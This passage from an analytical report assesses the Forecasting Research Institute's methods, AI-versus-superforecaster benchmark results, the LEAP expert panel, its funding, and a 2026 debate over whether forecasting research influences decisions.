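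The researchers asked people to imagine the government imposing the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged. This was a question about the policy's causal effect, which the conditional trees had not answered. An ordinary conditional forecast would have been misleading because governments are more likely to require masks when an epidemic is bad. A forecaster could therefore predict more deaths with a mandate than without one while believing that masks save lives.

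The two teams produced similar estimates. In the blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15* (2021), Scott Alexander compared their ranking of the policies with the scientific study he considered the best available and found the order basically reasonable. He added that closer agreement wouldn't have impressed him much, because the forecasters could have found the same study and copied it.

As that remark suggests, the method's main weakness is that it can reward conformity. To score well, a forecaster who thinks the other team is too optimistic should still submit an optimistic forecast, and one who knows something the other team doesn't should ignore it. The researchers' answer to the problem of private knowledge was to use large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5% (0.9^50). But people with similar training tend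 to miss the same things, and whoever finds the fact still has to persuade enough teammates to move the median.

The danger is greater with existential risk, where the experiment on checkable questions offers little reassurance. In the XPT, participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower estimates of the risks. This could mean that the less worried participants had better judgement, or it could result from people assuming that others think as they do. If the median is 1%, a person who believes 0.5% and assumes everyone agrees will be off by half a percentage point. A person who believes 20% will be off by nine points even after guessing that others are only half as worried. The first person would look like the better forecaster whatever the true risk was.

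FRI does not appear to have published a later experiment showing that reciprocal scoring improves long-run forecasts, so the public case for it still rests largely on the 2021 paper. The XPT used the method but had no comparison group, so it could not show whether the method helped.

### A one-hour test of forecasting skill

Reciprocal scoring depends on first finding good forecasters, which takes months with tournaments. FRI had promised a quicker and cheaper test. Himmelstein, Zhu and colleagues released *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* as a preprint on 18 November 2024, less than a month before the two-year horizon ended.

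The test combines real forecasting questions with short reasoning tasks. Some tasks measure whether people pay attention to base rates (how often something happens in general) and whether they revise a probability correctly when they get new evidence. Another checks whether they mistakenly think 9 in 100 is more than 1 in 10. These specialised skills predicted accuracy even after the researchers accounted for general intelligence.

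Forecasters can answer questions about numbers by giving quantiles. For example, a forecaster's 25% quantile for next month's oil price is the price per barrel that she thinks the market has a 25% chance of ending below. If she says $70 and the price is $80, her penalty under the standard scoring rule is a quarter of the $10 error, or 2.5 points. If the price is $60, the penalty is three-quarters of the error, or 7.5 points. She therefore does best by reporting the quantile she really believes. Several quantiles together show both her best guess and how sure she is of it, so one question can provide more information than a yes-or-no forecast would.

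The researchers report that the test explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.87 (the square root of 0.75) between test scores and accuracy. The 75% refers to differences between people, not to the share of a high scorer's forecasts that will be right. Using the test halves the typical error in predicting someone's accuracy. That is very good for an hour-long test, but part of the score depends on real questions that take a month or more to resolve. The reasoning tasks, which give a score at once, explain only about 40% of the variance by themselves.

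The top 20% of test-takers forecast about as accurately as established superforecasters. Two-thirds of the superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile, so an organisation that hired only from the top quarter would turn away a third of them. The test is better for identifying weak forecasters than for identifying the very best. A high score, like a good tournament record, is no evidence of skill at forecasting events as distant as 2100.

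In related work, researchers have tried to shorten the reasoning part with adaptive testing, which some school examinations use. A statistical model estimates how difficult each task is and how well it separates people of different ability, then selects the tasks that will reveal most about the person taking the test. In a separate dataset, scores on the selected tasks were closely related to later forecasting accuracy. In a talk called *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, the presenter noted that real forecasting questions are harder to use in this way. One likely reason is that a question about next month's oil price is useless once the month is over, whereas a reasoning task can be reused for years.

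### The audits and the platform

FRI does not appear to have published any report called an "Epistemic Audit", or to have said how many it has carried out. This is weak evidence about whether it did any, because an organisation might not want outsiders to read a list of its uncertainties and internal disagreements, and FRI says much of its advisory work is confidential. FRI has published tools that an organisation could use to run something like an audit itself. McCaslin and colleagues published a guide to their interviews, with a sample script, and FRI offers calculators for the value of information and for how much a question would narrow a disagreement between two people. The organisation would still need to find people willing to make dozens of difficult conditional forecasts.

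The research platform is also hard to trace. FRI set up an online forum and forecasting platform for the adversarial collaboration in 2023, but its published account does not make clear whether this was the modular system that Open Philanthropy had helped to fund. For the conditional trees, FRI collected forecasts with Qualtrics, a commercial survey tool, and a Google Sheets form. FRI had promised in its announcement to run large, statistically powerful studies on the platform, but neither of these AI projects was one. The adversarial collaboration had 22 participants, and the conditional trees project based its main comparison on the ratings of seven or eight superforecasters.

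## What else did the institute do, and has its work changed decisions?

ForecastBench and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) became FRI's two largest projects, though neither was in the announcement. ForecastBench tests how well AI systems forecast, and LEAP is a monthly survey about the future of AI. FRI also ran studies of AI's effects on biological risk and on the economy. Only one of the seven commitments, the conditional trees, was specifically about AI. But in spring 2026 Rosenberg wrote that most of FRI's funding had gone to AI-focused forecasting or to automating forecasting research, and that people should judge the institute mostly on that.

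### Testing AI against superforecasters

Language models learn from text that covers past events, so a test about those events may only show what a model has memorized. ForecastBench avoids this because it uses only questions about events that have not happened yet. FRI launched it in September 2024 and later opened it to outside entries, according to the Longterm Wiki. Software generates a set of 1,000 questions and regularly updates it.

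"Dataset questions" apply a template to regularly updated data such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. "Market questions" come from forecasting sites such as Metaculus and Polymarket, and often concern one-off events that take more judgement to forecast. FRI uses the version of the Brier score that counts only one of the two outcomes, so always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

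For the first comparison, superforecasters, members of the public and AI models answered 200 randomly chosen questions from the set. The superforecasters clearly beat the best model (p < 0.001), and so did the public's median forecast. A year later, the public's median had fallen from second place to 22nd, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* The best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 and the superforecasters scored 0.081, where lower is better. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, so FRI projected that they would match the superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

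In July 2026, FRI announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, gathers recent information, has several models forecast, and uses another model to weigh their reasoning. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, FRI had expected AI to match superforecasters on dataset questions in June and on market questions in August. AI did so in May and July, a month early in each case.

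FRI could not detect a difference in accuracy between Cassi's system and the superforecasters (p = 0.41), but this does not show that they are equally accurate. FRI last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and the newest models answered none of the same questions as its original human sample. FRI therefore compares them by adjusting each score for the difficulty of the questions. If the adjustment doesn't fully account for the difference in difficulty between the 2024 and 2026 questions, the ranking could wrongly favor either the models or the superforecasters.

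Good Judgment, in *Not So Fast*, objected to this "frozen human baseline". The company sells superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but FRI lists the same weakness among its caveats. FRI also keeps a preliminary leaderboard based on dataset questions that resolve early. In July, 17 entries on it ranked above the superforecasters. These early rankings can change as more questions resolve. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters on that board in March, but three had slipped below by April.

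The market questions have a different problem, because forecasters receive the current market price with each question. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 entrants did worse than the price they were given and that none reliably beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. An entrant could do very well by copying the price, so a tie on these questions is poor evidence that two forecasters have equally good judgement.

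A separate contest at Metaculus avoids the problem of the old baseline by having people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, compared with 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025. The 0.26-point difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), though four of the professionals outscored every individual bot. Together with the ForecastBench results, this makes it likely that the best AI systems are now about as accurate as very good human forecasters on ordinary short-run questions.

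If so, forecasts will become much cheaper. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while anyone can ask an AI system immediately. But a policymaker usually wants to know what will happen if she adopts a policy. AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when FRI tested them in about late 2025. People at FRI told Alexander that AI was probably still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, and that they were preparing a better test.

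Questions about a policy's causal effect, like those about mask mandates in the reciprocal-scoring experiment, are harder still. Nobody can rerun history to check the answers, so FRI is using *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision, and play it forward many times to see the effect. The game is much simpler than reality, but it should at least show whether an AI system confuses correlation with causation.

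### A panel that answers every month

FRI launched LEAP on 10 November 2025 with 339 experts, about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. It plans to survey them monthly for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP's aim as recording what these groups believe about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects, and why. Not everyone answers every survey. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had responses from 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. These experts are a broader group than the XPT's AI experts, many of whom already worked on existential risk.

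In the first results, experts expected AI to have large effects on society by 2040, but disagreed widely about how fast those effects would come. Industry leaders were far more optimistic than the experts or the public. According to AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*, experts expected AI to assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, up from 4.1%. They expected its share of US electricity use to rise from 1% to 7% by 2030 and 12% by 2040. They also thought 30% of adults would use AI companions by 2040.

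FRI initially misreported one widely repeated LEAP figure. It said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and compresses years of research into weeks. But FRI had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress at the end of 2030. Suppose someone sees a 30% chance that 70% of the panel will choose "rapid", and a 70% chance that only 5% will. Her answer should be 24.5% (0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 5), even though she thinks there is a 30% chance that most of the panel will call progress rapid. Readers pointed out the mistake, and FRI corrected its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. AIgazine's article has the original wording.

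The panel's main advantage over a single survey is that FRI can ask the same people the same question again. It first did so in the eighth wave, when it repeated a question from summer 2025, as its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* lists the ninth wave's questions, including ones about cybercrime, democratic backsliding, government restrictions on AI models, and the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, the same threshold as in the XPT.

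LEAP can also show which groups are too slow to expect AI progress. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* records that in the fifth wave, published in February 2026, the median superforecaster predicted that AI would beat the superforecasters' own score on ForecastBench by 2028. Superforecasters were more optimistic about AI on this question than any other group. Five months later, FRI announced that AI had probably drawn level with them. The 2028 forecast now looks conservative, but this doesn't yet prove it too slow, since it was a forecast of when AI would pull ahead.

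### Biological risk and the economy

In July 2025 FRI published a study in which a panel forecast how large language models might affect biological risk. FRI's work in this area covers both the size of the risk and how much various safeguards would reduce it. Rosenberg said that superforecasters and specialists have been fairly close on such questions and on cybersecurity. By contrast, the two groups reached a stalemate over human extinction. Nearer and more specific dangers may be easier to agree about, though agreement doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate.

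For its study of AI and the economy, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 experts from AI industry and policy, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. It worked with researchers from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Yale, Stanford and the University of Pennsylvania. Rosenberg justifies the study by arguing that governments will probably spend billions responding to AI's economic effects, relying largely on economists' advice, while some AI researchers think the economists are badly mistaken. Recording everyone's forecasts now will let people see later who deserved to be trusted. Much of the benefit therefore depends on governments acting on the record once some of the forecasts have resolved.

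### The money

Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in late 2025, paid for much of this work. Good Ventures dates its first large commitment to FRI to December 2022, with the amount updated the following June. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* dates the largest to February 2025 and also lists three small awards. Open Philanthropy paid separately for the panel of AI experts and supported work on the benchmark with the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt's laboratory.

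| Purpose | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Science of forecasting (two grants over three years) | December 2022 | $6,305,675 |
| General support (two grants over three years) | February 2025 | $10,080,000 |
| Panel of AI experts (two years) | Not stated | $1,071,000 |
| Project for forecasters who disagree about AI | Not stated | $150,000 |
| Forecasting benchmark | Not stated | $100,000 |
| Prize for the XPT report | Not stated | $75,000 |
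| Analysis of historical forecasts | Not stated | $60,000 |

These total about $17.8 million. Coefficient Giving does not appear to have announced a later grant to FRI, but the 2025 support should last until about early 2028.

Meanwhile the funder, Coefficient Giving, closed its forecasting programme. In a notice added on 25 February 2026 to its *Request for Proposals*, a call for work on AI forecasting and reasoning with a planned budget of $8–10 million, it said it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would support fewer proposals than it had announced. The fund became inactive on 30 March, though Coefficient Giving says it still makes "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as its transformative AI fund. Neither notice includes a judgement of FRI.

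### The 2026 dispute over results

That spring, a former number one forecaster on Manifold published *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* on the EA Forum. He compared forecasting to cryptocurrency, as a tool whose fans look for problems to use it on. He estimated that effective altruists had put nearly $100 million into the field, and argued that by now it should have results as visible as getting hens out of cages or lifting families out of poverty. He wrote that a funder can reasonably support risky projects in the hope of a few big successes, but then has to stop funding the ones that don't succeed. He suspected that forecasting survived because it was fun and had become part of the community's culture.

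Some of this criticism hardly applies to FRI, because many of the critic's examples are betting markets on sport or trivia. Rosenberg replied that FRI exists largely to do what those markets can't. Markets give people little reason to make long-run forecasts or explain their reasoning, and they have no good way to forecast the effects of a policy. The complaint about missing results does apply, since by then FRI had been working for more than three years with many millions of dollars in grants.

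Rosenberg answered that much of the impact is confidential. He said FRI had informed decisions about AI companies' scaling policies, which set out the safeguards needed as models become more capable. He said it had also advised senior US national security officials and informed research at American and British agencies. Some of this work may be what the announcement called Epistemic Audits. As public evidence, he pointed to press coverage and to citations in the *International AI Safety Report*, the *AI Index* and reports by the RAND Corporation. The citations show that people who write for policymakers find FRI's work useful, but not that it changed any policymaker's decisions.

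Rosenberg's best public example involves FRI's own funder, Coefficient Giving. XPT participants expected AI systems to reach the top of most existing benchmarks within a few years, and their disagreement about AI's impact did not depend on progress on those benchmarks. Rosenberg said FRI was told that these findings helped prompt Coefficient Giving's call for better AI benchmarks, which cites the XPT. An outsider can trace the path from forecast to decision in this case, but the funder was already committed to forecasting, and the example doesn't show that the new benchmarks improved anything.

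The critic replied that people whose jobs depend on forecasting should assume they overrate it. He offered to sign a confidentiality agreement to see the private evidence. He also proposed that FRI estimate the value of each decision and how much more likely FRI had made it. By that method, making a $1.8 billion decision one percentage point more likely would be worth $18 million, roughly the total of FRI's listed grants. A few successes could therefore justify the budget, but both estimates would be guesses, and the critic distrusts arguments that multiply a small percentage by a large sum.

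Others doubted that influence is always good. One commenter thought AI companies' scaling policies were poor, and that superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk might have made them worse. Rosenberg answered that FRI's advice had mainly concerned biological and cyber risks, where superforecasters and specialists largely agree. Another commenter objected that his defence of FRI relied almost entirely on its AI work, so FRI should be compared with other uses of AI safety money. Rosenberg broadly accepted this. He also agreed that it was not enough to say that forecasts had informed a policy, and said FRI had given its funders its case studies to assess.

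He thought the institute was fairly compared with think tanks and with groups that publish data for general use, such as Our World in Data, whose benefits are spread widely and hard to measure. That comparison seems right for LEAP and ForecastBench. It fits the private advice less well, because that work has identifiable clients who could say, at least anonymously, what they changed.

Rosenberg himself criticized both the field and FRI, writing that the impact of forecasting research had been "far from the dream" he had long had for it. He said experts and superforecasters had often underestimated AI progress, and FRI had not yet identified which of them to trust, though it hoped to do so through LEAP. He also said FRI's studies included too few people who expect AI to transform the world soon to properly test that view against predictions of more gradual change. He wanted more detailed written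 research alongside the numbers. He promised a fuller account of FRI's impact, but FRI does not appear to have published it by early December 2026.

### Getting anyone to use a forecast

Another reply accepted most of the critic's evidence but disagreed about the cause. It came from a businessman who had run internal prediction markets since 2006 and whose companies had worked with more than 150 firms, agencies and think tanks. He said clients had cancelled because too few employees took part or because managers ignored the results, but never because the forecasts weren't accurate enough. For managers, acting on a forecast could mean admitting a mistake or giving up some control. He thought funders should spend less on accuracy and more on getting organizations to act on forecasts, for example by having leaders agree in advance what they would do if a forecast passed a certain level.

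His company now sells something close to what he recommends, and clients may be too polite to say that a forecast was useless. But people in quite different positions made similar points. A grantmaker at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, knew of no important institution that would respond differently to a forecast of 65% than to one of 63%. He thought the main benefit often came from producing a forecast, which forces people to ask better questions and bring disagreements into the open. He also thought it was too early to know whether the field's spending had been worthwhile. The head of the Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy, had worked at the British Treasury and found that senior officials often didn't know which risks to ask about.

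If these practitioners are right, ForecastBench addresses a smaller part of the problem than its results suggest, because a cheap and accurate forecast doesn't help an official who hasn't found the right question or doesn't want to hear the answer. FRI's conditional trees and its work on safeguards come closer to what they want. One direct way to test whether forecasts change decisions would be to give them to some decision-makers and not to others, then compare what the two groups do. An economist in the same discussion was planning a randomised trial of this kind.
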